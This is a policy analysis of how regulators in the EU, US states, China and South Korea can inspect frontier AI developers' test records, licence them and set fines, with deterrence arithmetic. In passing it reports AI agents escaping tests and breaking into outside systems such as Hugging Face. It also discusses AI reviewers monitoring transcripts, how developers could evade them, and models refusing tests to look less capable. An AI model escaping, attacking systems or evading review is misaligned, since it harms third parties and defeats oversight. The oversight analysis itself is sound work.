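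Article 75a also lets officials order a company to keep all the data and documents they consider necessary for checking compliance. This power would be valuable for models, but the articles on models have no equivalent, so nothing in them expressly requires a developer that expects questions about an old test to stop deleting the transcripts. Those articles don't mention interviews either, although McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations.

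### Inspection powers elsewhere

California's SB 53 creates a duty to report but no right to inspect. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of risk assessments, and largely has to accept them as submitted. Developers must keep unredacted versions of the documents they publish, but SB 53 does not require them to show those versions to an official. The attorney general, who enforces the law, can subpoena records under California's general rules on investigations, but this power is more useful for investigating a suspected breach than for finding out whether one has occurred.

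Examiners at New York's Department of Financial Services can go through the books of the banks the department supervises without first suspecting them of anything. From January 2027, a new office in the department will receive filings and incident reports from AI developers under the RAISE Act, and will be able to make further rules. But the act does not expressly give the office a similar right to examine developers' test records or models.

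Illinois law gives the right to inspect a developer's records to an outside auditor. From 2028, state officials will learn about most of those records only through the auditor's annual report.

South Korea goes further than any of these states. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful systems to assess and reduce risks, and to report to the Ministry of Science and ICT on what they have done. If the ministry suspects a breach or receives a complaint, it can demand documents and send officials into a company's offices to examine its books and files. The act has no specific rules about access to weights or officials running their own tests. The ministry has said it will refrain from most investigations for at least the first year.

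| Law | Who may inspect | Test records | Premises | The model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on models | AI Office and its experts | On request | No | Yes, including weights and code |
| EU AI Act, rules on certain AI systems | AI Office | On request or during a visit | Yes, within the EU | Access to the system |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Ministry of Science and ICT | After a complaint or on suspicion | Yes | No specific power |
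| California's SB 53 | Nobody under the act itself | Only by subpoena under general law | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | No express inspection right | Filings and incident reports only | No | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Outside auditor | What the audit reasonably requires | No specific power | No duty to test it |

US federal officials can sometimes use older laws instead. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) links to reports that on 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents about safety incidents. Such a demand is compulsory, but it has to be part of an investigation into something like deceptive or unfair business practices. The commission would find it hard to use one against a developer that tested its model badly but made no claims about the test and harmed no consumer.

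### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The EU first used its new powers within weeks of getting them. OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily briefed the Commission about their models' attacks on outside organisations, as The Financial Express reported on 31 July, two days before the AI Office could enforce the rules.

In late August the Commission sent formal requests to some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that officials wanted to know how the companies prevented people, or AI, from stealing their models. They also asked how much access outside evaluators received, what the companies did with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored use of their models after release. Some developers received no request because officials had been in close contact with them for months. By 1 September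 the Commission had sent questions about safety or copyright to more than 30 unnamed companies, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

In October, a report from the news agency AWP, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as investigating both companies over the attacks. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that the AI Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient. Article 91 exists for this situation, since a company that briefs officials voluntarily also chooses what to tell them.

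According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026), the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests each and received the replies on 24 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected European companies, and how the developers had changed their risk assessments since. The question about the number of incidents is the most revealing, because the Scientific Panel had warned Virkkunen in October that many might be going unreported. A company takes a greater risk by omitting an incident from its reply to a formal request than by never volunteering it.

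On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials had sent requests for information and were assessing the replies. The inquiry was thus still at the first of the three stages, more than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Opening proceedings would start the process that can end in a fine, but officials would learn nothing new about the models from it. To learn more, they would need better answers or an evaluation under Article 92, which they can begin whether or not they have opened proceedings.

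### Whether the law covers testing

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act therefore clearly does not apply to the incident, in which an agent escaped from a test. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that the agent had entered service by escaping. He believed the law's drafters never imagined such an escape.

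A Commission official, speaking anonymously, accepted part of this argument. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act would become enforceable if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the Euronews report, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, writes that the interpretation could lead to the first legal disputes between the Commission and the companies.

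The comparison explains why officials want to act, but it is a weak reading of the text. The exemption depends on whether a model has gone on the market, and breaking into somebody's computer does not put a model on the market. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory to gather data, and no one intended these tests to leave the laboratory.

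Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument. It requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the *development* of a model, as well as from its sale or use. The word "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. Bloomberg's sources also suggest that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, the Commission would be asking whether a company that already sells powerful models in Europe had properly assessed the dangers of its work, rather than regulating the test itself.

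The answer may differ between models, even within one incident. In the Hugging Face attack, the exemption is a much better defence for the prototype, which OpenAI never intended to release, than for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the courts accept that defence, the AI Office will have the least right to see the models it most needs to ask about, which are those too new or too dangerous to sell.

Both companies have signed the Code of Practice and replied to the Commission's requests. Their replies avoided a fight over the exemption for now, but they did not concede the point. A fine would give them a good reason to raise it in court. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, so a case could also become a trade dispute.

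### Trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to worry about inspectors. A leading model's source code and training methods are very valuable to competitors, and a test record can reveal its weaknesses. An expert who sees this information will still know it after the evaluation ends.

The EU rules deal with this mainly through confidentiality. The Commission may not disclose business secrets that it obtains in proceedings unless an exception applies, and it must warn a company before overriding a claim to secrecy. The company then has one week to object. If it does, the Commission can still decide to disclose the information, but it must notify the company of that decision and wait at least a week before disclosing anything. Outside experts must promise confidentiality and maintain security procedures. The check on experts' contracts with other developers also makes it less likely that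 somebody who works for a competitor will see the code.

Officials can require a company to justify each claim of confidentiality, supply a redacted version, and describe what it has removed. If it doesn't, they may treat the material as not confidential. This is stricter than California's rule, under which the developer makes its own redactions and no official routinely compares them with the original.

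Trade secrets are a reason to control who sees the records and what they may do with them, but a much weaker reason to withhold the records from everyone. Bank examiners and drug regulators routinely handle valuable secrets, and companies in those industries have continued to innovate.

### Security of the weights

Stolen weights would be more serious than a leaked document. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train away its refusals. Every additional person with access is another target for thieves, and a government agency that held the weights of several leading models would be a more attractive target than any single developer.

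Inspectors rarely need a copy of the model's weights. The regulation refers to access to weights and servers, and requires that access to be appropriate to the evaluation. Inspectors could run their tests on the developer's machines without removing the weights. A hostile developer might interfere with such a test, so they would need to check that they were using the right model. They could compare its hash with one the developer had deposited before release.

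If the Commission has a developer switch off logging, a thief using an inspector's password would be much harder to spot, because access logs are one of the ways a security team notices an intruder. The Commission could reduce this danger by leaving on the logs that record who connected, when, and how much data they moved, and switching off only those that record the questions and answers. The regulation permits this, because officials may require a developer to disable logging only to the extent necessary.

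The Commission's own security would matter too. In August it asked developers how they stopped people from stealing their models, and any developer that has to give inspectors access could fairly ask the Commission the same question.

### Staff who can use the access

The hardest objection to answer is that regulators lack the staff to use these powers. The AI Office already had well over 100 staff, many with other duties, and the Commission announced in July 2026 that 38 more would monitor AI companies. Within a month, requests had gone out to more than 30 companies, so there was little more than one new official for each. The Scientific Panel adds 60 experts, but they are advisers on two-year terms, not full-time inspectors.

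The United States keeps at least two resident inspectors at each of its more than 50 nuclear power plants, which takes over 100 people, not counting the specialists who support them. There are far fewer frontier AI developers, so keeping two or three inspectors at each could be feasible. But AI models change much faster than reactors, and a developer may test several new versions of a model in a week.

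Reading the records by hand would be impractical. When Anthropic searched its old tests, a first scan left 9.2 million transcripts that needed a closer look. If all 38 new officials did nothing but read for eight hours a day, at five minutes per transcript, they would get through about 3,650 a day and finish in around eleven years. They would have to use AI for most of the reading, as Anthropic did, and spend their own time on the small number that mattered.

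Other regulators are in a weaker position. California's Office of Emergency Services deals mainly with fires, floods and earthquakes rather than AI. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025, making it one of the best-equipped government testers, but it can test models before release only if their developers agree.

The EU rules let the Commission hire outside experts, but the people who know how to test frontier models mostly work for the developers or have recently had contracts with them, which counts against them when the Commission judges their independence. If it judges independence strictly, it may struggle to find qualified people without such ties. It can appoint members of the Scientific Panel without a further selection procedure, which is probably the quickest way to find people who can do a first evaluation.

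## Licences, registrations and filings

Inspectors need a way to deal with a company that refuses them access or shows them false records. They can usually fine it, and some regulators can also make it stop operating. The power to stop it often depends on what the company needed before it could start, such as a licence, a registration or a filing. The requirement's official name is a poor guide to its strength, so it is better to ask what happens to a company that lacks or loses what it needs.

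A licence is official permission for an activity that would be unlawful without it. The authority can refuse or withdraw a licence, and a company that loses its licence has to stop the activity. Registration puts a company on an official list, and a filing is a document submitted to an authority. Some registrations and filings need the authority's approval and others don't, so the penalty for going without one ranges from a small fine to closure. In the AI laws of New York and Illinois, a disclosure statement is a filing in which a developer identifies itself, its owners and the people officials should contact.

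### Meat plants and peanut butter

An American plant that slaughters cattle or pigs for sale across state lines cannot operate without federal inspection. Inspectors from the Department of Agriculture examine each animal before slaughter and each carcass afterwards. If the department withdraws them, the plant has to close. This permission, legally a "grant of inspection", works as a licence. Since the late 1990s the plants have also written their own safety plans and kept records of how they follow them. The department relies on those records a good deal, and a plant that refuses to show them risks being shut down.

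The FDA, which regulates most other food, requires much less at the start. A factory has to register, but the FDA does not inspect it first or judge whether its owners are competent. Before 2011, registration was little more than an address list. A law passed that year lets the agency suspend a factory's registration if its food is reasonably likely to cause serious illness or death, and no food may leave the factory during the suspension.

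The FDA first used this power in November 2012, against Sunland, a peanut butter maker in New Mexico. Investigators had linked its products to a *Salmonella* outbreak that made 42 people ill in 20 states. Sunland's own records showed that it had shipped at least part of eight lots after its tests found *Salmonella* in them. The Peanut Corporation of America had done much the same four years earlier, when the FDA had no such power.

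Losing a registration can therefore be as serious as losing a licence. The two systems differ more in the work they require of officials. The Department of Agriculture has to send inspectors to every slaughterhouse, whereas the FDA can concentrate on factories that give it cause for concern.

### China's filing system

In China, the state relies on AI developers' own safety tests before a product reaches the public. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion have had to assess the service's safety and file the assessment with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. A public chatbot can't lawfully launch until the regulator accepts the filing, so in practice the filing is close to a licence, although Chinese law calls it *bei'an* (putting something on record) and has a separate word for a licence.

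The tests follow *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), published by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei's cloud business, which all have their own AI services, were among the companies that helped draft it. TC260 wrote it to inform a later national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025 with much the same tests. The developer writes its own bank of questions, draws a random sample from it and marks the model's answers.

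| What the developer tests | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to risky questions | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |
| Training data, checked by hand | – | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |

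An answer or an item of data is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. The test also includes questions that the model should answer, because a chatbot that refused everything would otherwise get full marks. These questions cover subjects such as Chinese history and culture, which a cautious developer might prefer its model to avoid.

The samples are large enough that luck plays a small part in any one test. A model that answers acceptably 88% of the time would reach the 90% pass mark on a sample of 1,000 questions only about 3% of the time. But a company that drew ten such samples would have about a one-in-four chance of passing at least once, and could then report only the sample that passed.

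A bigger problem is that the company writes the questions, so it can choose easy ones or train the model on them. Officials therefore ask questions of their own. The company sends its assessment and test questions to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, which reviews them and tries out the model. The national office then does its own review. In July 2024 the Financial Times described a Hangzhou company whose model failed the first time, for reasons that were unclear to the company. The company got the model through some months later, after asking other companies what they had done. Keeping the official questions secret makes them hard to prepare for, but a company that doesn't know why it failed may just make its model refuse more questions.

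The regulator had accepted filings for 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them in that year, and the total passed 600 in late 2025. Products that only connect to another company's filed model go through a lighter local registration. TC260 requires a company that builds on someone else's model to use one already on file, so officials can trace a chatbot back to its underlying model.

Developers must also be able to show where their training data came from. They need a licence for data that others have published for reuse, records of what they collected themselves, contracts for what they bought, and users' authorisation for anything taken from conversations. They may not use a source if more than 5% of its material is illegal or "unhealthy". An official who doubts the reported quality of the data can therefore ask for the documents showing where it came from.

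### What the Chinese tests leave out

Eight of the 31 risks concern what the state calls core socialist values, and include inciting people to subvert state power. Nine concern discrimination. The rest concern commercial wrongdoing, privacy and other personal rights, and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Much of the list is censorship, and nearly all of it concerns what a chatbot says to its users.

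None of the required tests measures whether a model can break out of a browser's sandbox or replace a scarce expert on a weapons project. The 2024 document tells companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people or copy or modify itself, and to watch for AI helping with malware or with biological or chemical weapons. But it sets no question bank, sample size or pass mark for those dangers, so a company can comply by saying it has paid attention to them.

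The filing duty covers only services offered to the public in mainland China, so a developer can use a model internally without filing anything. Under the same rule, OpenAI would not have had to file the research prototype that took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Chinese officials can check a developer's results fairly easily because anyone with an account can ask a chatbot about history and read the reply. Repeating a test of cyberattack skills takes far more work and more access. China's experience is therefore good evidence that a state can process hundreds of self-assessments and repeat simple tests, but much weaker evidence that officials could do the same for frontier developers' tests of dangerous abilities.

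### Disclosure statements in New York and Illinois

From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires the statement to list the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts. A privately held company has to list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, and everyone who did in the previous five years.

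Illinois's governor signed a similar law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). In the version the Illinois General Assembly enacted, the duty to file a statement starts on the same day as New York's, and the required contents are nearly identical. Developers must renew the statement every year in Illinois and every two years in New York, or sooner in either state if the model changes hands or the information changes materially. Both states publish a list of the developers that have filed and charge them for the cost of running the scheme.

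The ban on developing a model without a current statement resembles a licensing rule, but the statement contains no test results, and neither law expressly lets officials refuse or cancel it because a model is dangerous. A developer that doesn't file, or doesn't correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day ($365,000 a year) after notice and a hearing. Even the smallest company covered, with revenue just above $500 million, takes in enough to cover a year's penalties in less than seven hours.

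The ban on operating without a statement may matter more than the daily penalty. New York's attorney general can ask a court to stop a business that persistently breaks the law, and a developer without a statement would be breaking it every day. It is not clear whether the state would seek such an order. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that fail to register. The attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In any case, a large developer has little reason to risk a lawsuit to avoid disclosing its address.

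New York could ask for more later. The statement must contain whatever information the new AI office requires, and *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) allows the office to make rules and consider further reporting duties, such as having developers submit their safety frameworks. The office might try to require a list of every safety test a developer has started, like a laboratory's master schedule. A developer could argue that a form meant to identify companies does not extend to test records, and a court might agree.

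For now, these statements are registrations backed by a small penalty. Officials can use them to identify developers and find out whom to call after an incident, but for little else. They cover development as well as release, so a company that trains a frontier model in New York and never sells it still has to file, whereas China's system would not cover that company.

### Emergency orders in Congress

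Congress has considered stronger controls since at least 2023. In May of that year OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke the licences. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system run by an independent body. A later Senate bill would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power. None of these proposals became law.

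The main House bill now takes a different approach and would let developers release models without permission. Those above a certain size would have to register, and the government could stop them in an emergency. The bill's only licences are for the outside organisations that would assess the biggest developers. Its leading sponsors are Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its introduction as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026.

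According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines this as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". The Secretary could issue a 45-day provisional order on a preliminary finding, normally after warning the developer and giving it a chance to fix the problem. A final order would need a full written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Each order would have to state what the developer must do to have it lifted. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

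The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. This is the most important difference from a licence, where the company has to satisfy the authority. Suppose a developer has deleted the transcripts of a worrying test. If it were applying for a licence, it might be refused for lack of evidence that its model was safe. Under an emergency order, the deletion would help the developer, because the Secretary would have less evidence of danger. A licensed outside assessor that found an imminent risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, which would partly make up for the missing evidence, but the assessor couldn't read the deleted transcripts either.

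In June 2026, without a law of this kind, the US government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Members of Congress from both parties asked what the legal basis was, and Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, sued. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would then at least know what officials had to prove and when an order would end.

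On 17 September the bill was still in the Energy and Commerce Committee, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. By 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The original would have displaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but the new version would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require more incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors.

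Trahan's revisions of 19 November also include corrective orders. Orders of this kind require a company to fix a problem, usually while it carries on working. Since 1974, British safety inspectors have been able to issue similar orders, called improvement notices, like the one planned for English cattle keepers. They can also issue prohibition notices, which stop dangerous work. An AI regulator would probably need corrective orders more often than orders to stop work, because few faults in a developer's testing will amount to an imminent catastrophe.

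A second group of representatives, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, has published only an outline of its bill, the SAFE AI Act. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, but without the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto by President Trump.

### The case for licensing

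Supporters of licensing argue that the threat of losing a licence deters a company more than a fine does. In Illinois, the fine for a first violation can't exceed $1 million. A developer with $500 million in yearly revenue would lose more than that in a single day off the market. Bigger developers would lose more, so legislators wouldn't have to keep raising the penalty.

The comparison is correct, but it assumes that the regulator would carry out the threat. Suppose that withdrawing a licence would cost a developer $2 billion, and that the regulator would do it in one proven case out of a hundred. A developer caught misreporting then faces an expected loss of $20 million. If a short suspension costs $100 million and the regulator imposes it in half of such cases, the expected loss is $50 million. The suspension is the better deterrent in this example because the regulator uses it more often.

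A stronger argument is that the authority can make access to records a condition of the permission. The FDA similarly refuses to consider studies from laboratories that bar its inspectors. An AI licence could require the developer to number every test before it starts, keep the transcripts, and let officials repeat the test. If the records of a test were missing, the developer could not rely on its result.

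Legislators could get part of this effect without a licence. British cattle keepers have to prove an untagged animal's identity. Similarly, if a developer couldn't produce a model's test records, an AI law could presume that the model had crossed a danger threshold and require the stronger safeguards for that threshold. This would give developers a good reason to keep their transcripts, without requiring an official to approve the model.

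Licensing also appeals to people who want officials to decide before any harm occurs, but the licence has to apply early enough. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a licence to release them would have come too late. The authority would have had to license development or set conditions for testing dangerous models.

Even when a regulator decides in time, it may be relying on the company's own account. The US Federal Aviation Administration must certify an aircraft type before airlines can fly it. It certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017, with Boeing employees doing much of the work on its behalf. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down. The agency had full power to refuse the certificate but didn't know enough to use that power. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that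 killed 346 people.

### Objections to licensing

Licensing may protect large companies from competition, because an application costs a small company as much as it costs a large one. If preparing one costs $20 million, that is 4% of yearly revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and 0.04% for one that takes in $50 billion. Some critics suspected Altman of wanting this protection when he called for licensing in 2023.

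A high threshold removes much of the problem. The FRONTIER Act's duties for large developers would apply only to companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, so a $20 million application would be at most 2% of that spending. China has accepted hundreds of filings, which suggests that compulsory approval need not leave a market to a few companies. But a Chinese developer has to write and mark a few thousand questions, which costs much less than a long trial of whether novices can make a pathogen.

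The shortage of experts is a more serious difficulty. An inspector can choose which developers to look at, but a licensing authority has to decide every application, including those for harmless models. If it has too few experts, it will either keep companies waiting or approve whatever they send in. New York has started to build its own expertise. The Paypers describes a new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, that will evaluate advanced models and help the state's AI office review safety frameworks.

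Licensing the developer instead of each model would reduce the regulator's work. The Department of Agriculture approves a meat plant as a whole rather than holding a hearing for each batch. An AI authority could decide whether a company's testing, record-keeping and security were good enough, and then inspect from time to time. It would have to rely on the company's reports between inspections, so this kind of licence would suit developers whose earlier reports had proved reliable.

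Regulators may also hesitate to use their power to close a business. In 2024, a *Listeria* outbreak caused by meat from a Boar's Head plant in Virginia killed ten people. Inspectors had recorded 69 breaches there in about a year, including mould, insects and dripping water. The government had the records, the access and the power to stop production, but it suspended the plant only after the outbreak. AI developers would be even harder to close, because many other businesses build their products on a leading model and would suffer from its withdrawal although they had done nothing wrong.

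Courts can weaken the threat too. In 1999 the Department of Agriculture tried to withdraw its inspectors from Supreme Beef, a Texas meat-grinding company that had failed three rounds of *Salmonella* tests. The company sued, and a judge kept the plant open. An appeal court ruled in 2001 that the department had exceeded its powers, because the bacteria might have arrived in meat from suppliers and so did not prove that the plant was dirty. A licensing law for AI would have to state which test results justify a suspension, or developers would make similar arguments about their models.

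Smaller sanctions would be easier to use. An authority could stop a developer from releasing new models while letting its customers keep the old ones, or switch off only a model's most dangerous functions. It could also copy the FDA by letting every developer register freely and suspending the registration of any that hid or falsified its test records. Officials would then have to prove only that the records were missing or false, which is much easier than proving that a model is dangerous.

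## When honest reporting pays

A developer that falsifies its test results risks a penalty, but it may think the risk worth taking. Suppose a false report earns the developer an amount *g* if nobody notices, perhaps because it can release a model sooner or do without an expensive safeguard. If the regulator catches it, the developer loses that gain and pays a penalty *F*. Writing *p* for the chance of getting caught, a false report is worth on average

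(1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *F*

more than an honest one. Honesty pays when this is zero or less, which means

*p* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *F*)

A lie might be worth $100 million to a developer, which is less than a day's revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. With a fine of $1 million, honesty pays only if the chance of getting caught is at least 99%. A fine of $1 million a day for a year lowers that threshold to 21.5%, and a fine of $1.5 billion, or 3% of a $50 billion turnover, lowers it to about 6%.

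This assumes that a developer that gets caught loses everything the lie earned. If it keeps the gain, honesty pays only when *p* × *F* is at least *g*, and a $1 million fine can't deter a lie worth $100 million even if the regulator catches every liar. In most real cases, the developer would probably keep part of the gain, because the model may have been on sale for months before anybody finds out.

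An honest report may also cost more to produce than a false one. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), a paper on AI systems that submit their reasoning to an auditor, includes this cost in its version of the rule. (The printed inequality swaps the costs of honest and false reports, but the payoffs above it imply the correct one.) If an honest test costs $20 million more than a sham one, the chance of detection must be 7.5%, instead of about 6%, for the $1.5 billion fine to deter false reporting.

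The chance of catching a false report is the chance of inspecting it multiplied by the chance that the inspection finds the falsehood. A regulator that inspected a quarter of all reports, and recognised a quarter of the false ones it inspected, would catch one false report in 16. That rate is just high enough for the $1.5 billion fine to make honest reporting pay, but far too low for the other fines to do so.

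### The maximum fines

The American state laws have low maximum fines. The last column of the table gives the chance of detection at which a lie worth $100 million becomes unprofitable.

| Law | Maximum fine | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 99% |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 99%, then 97% |
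| Illinois's SB 315 | $1 million per violation, $3 million for repeat violations | 99%, then 97% |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill in Congress) | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order | 21.5% if a $1 million violation lasts a year |
| EU AI Act, rules on models | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 6% for a turnover of $50 billion |

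California's maximum penalty depends on how a court counts violations. If a court treated a misleading report as 100 separate violations, the maximum would rise to $100 million, and the chance of detection needed for honest reporting to pay would fall to 50%. Under the FRONTIER Act, the maximum depends on how long a false report goes uncorrected. If the developer corrected it after 90 days, the maximum would be $90 million and the chance needed would be 53%.

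When fines are based on turnover, smaller companies face smaller fines, but they may gain just as much from lying. A developer with $500 million in revenue would face a maximum fine of €15 million in the EU, so a lie worth $100 million would pay unless the chance of detection was at least about 85%, assuming the developer loses the gain if caught.

The odds of enforcement also depend on how many people can bring a case. In Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce the law (Berlinger and Correa, 2026, *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill*). The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general who opted in bring cases alongside the U.S. attorney general, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Developers then couldn't count on being left alone because one office was overworked or friendly.

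Fines are only part of the penalty. If exposure also cost a developer $400 million in lost customers, the chance of exposure needed to make honest reporting pay in California would drop from 99% to 20%. A regulator that can withdraw permission to operate can threaten a much larger loss. But customers may not care much about a misreported safety test, particularly if they like the model, so a legislature would be rash to rely on them for most of the deterrence.

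### Finding six transcripts among 141,006

A regulator could inspect every frontier developer each year because there are so few. The chance of catching a developer that misreports its results would then depend almost entirely on what an inspection could find.

Rare incidents are hard to find by reading a sample of transcripts. Claude broke into real systems in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. Anthropic didn't know about these six, so it wasn't lying, but a dishonest developer might hide something about as rare. An inspector who reads a random share *f* of the transcripts misses each of the six with probability 1 − *f*, and all six with probability (1 − *f*)⁶. Reading 1% of the transcripts gives a 6% chance of finding at least one, and reading 10% gives 47%. For a 95% chance, the inspector must read about 39%, or some 55,000 transcripts.

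At five minutes each, reading the transcripts would take the European Commission's 38 new officials about three weeks. But five minutes is optimistic, because the runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work by the model. If a transcript took an hour to read, the same officials would need about 180 working days, doing little else.

Common faults are much easier to find than rare ones. If one transcript in a hundred showed a fault, a regulator who read 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding one, whether the developer had ten thousand transcripts or ten million. A small sample would therefore probably reveal that a developer routinely let its model refuse test questions and counted the refusals as failures, though it would probably miss a single terrible run.

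Software could read every transcript. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, uses AI reviewers to look for cheating in test transcripts. It gives the reviewer the transcript and a list of known ways to cheat on that test, with examples of what to count and what to ignore. The list ends with a general category for anything else, and the reviewer can also flag cases where cheating led directly to a solution. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a case study from Britain's AI Security Institute, examined 6,390 transcripts for problems including refusals and faulty use of tools, both of which can make a model look less capable than it is.

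An AI reviewer that reads every transcript doesn't have to be very good. If it recognises 39% of the bad ones, it has the same 95% chance of finding at least one of the six as a perfect reader with a 39% sample. This assumes that its mistakes are independent, which they probably aren't, because four of the six runs came from the same test and the same model. A reviewer that misjudged one of those might well misjudge all four. If each of the three incidents counts as only one chance of detection, the reviewer must recognise 63% of them to have the same 95% chance, which still seems achievable. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless transcripts, people would have about 1,400 to read.

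Automated reading therefore answers most of the objection about the number of transcripts. It can't help with transcripts the developer has deleted or left out, and a model's written reasoning can persuade an AI reviewer, just as it can a human. The regulator should keep its instructions to the AI reviewer secret, or a dishonest developer could run the same check before submitting its transcripts and remove whatever was flagged.

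### Why higher fines may only reduce inspections

So far the chance of inspection has been a fixed number. In practice regulators decide how often to inspect, and they may inspect less if they think most reports are honest. Game theorists study this as the inspection game, in which the developer chooses whether to lie and the regulator chooses whether to inspect, each without knowing the other's choice.

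Suppose an inspection costs the regulator $2 million and always catches a false report, and catching one is worth $40 million to the regulator. Inspecting is then worthwhile only if more than 2/40, or 5%, of reports are false. The regulator would inspect every report if the share were higher, making lying unprofitable, and would stop inspecting if it were lower, making lying profitable again. In equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its behaviour, so exactly 5% of reports are false and the regulator inspects just often enough to make lying and honesty equally profitable. That inspection rate is *g* / (*g* + *F*), the same fraction as before.

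If the fine rises from $365 million to $1.5 billion, the inspection rate for a lie worth $100 million falls from 21.5% to about 6%, which saves the regulator money. The share of false reports stays at 5% because it depends only on the regulator's costs and benefits. George Tsebelis, a political scientist, drew attention to this result in 1989.

By the same reasoning, cheaper and more accurate inspections would reduce lying. If automated reading cut the cost of an inspection from $2 million to $500,000, the share of false reports would fall from 5% to 1.25%. If inspections still cost $2 million but found only half of the false reports, the share would double to 10%.

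Experiments and simulations both give good reasons not to take the result about fines literally. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies the game to an AI model that solves problems and another that audits it, cites laboratory experiments with human players. When the experimenters raised the punishment, inspectors inspected less, as the theory predicts, but offenders also responded to the punishment more than the theory predicts. The standard result assumes an unlimited population, but in the simulations in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025), where the population is finite and chance plays a part, high penalties were very effective at suppressing violations. Frontier developers are few, so the finite version is closer to their situation, although they presumably choose more deliberately than simulated offenders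 do.

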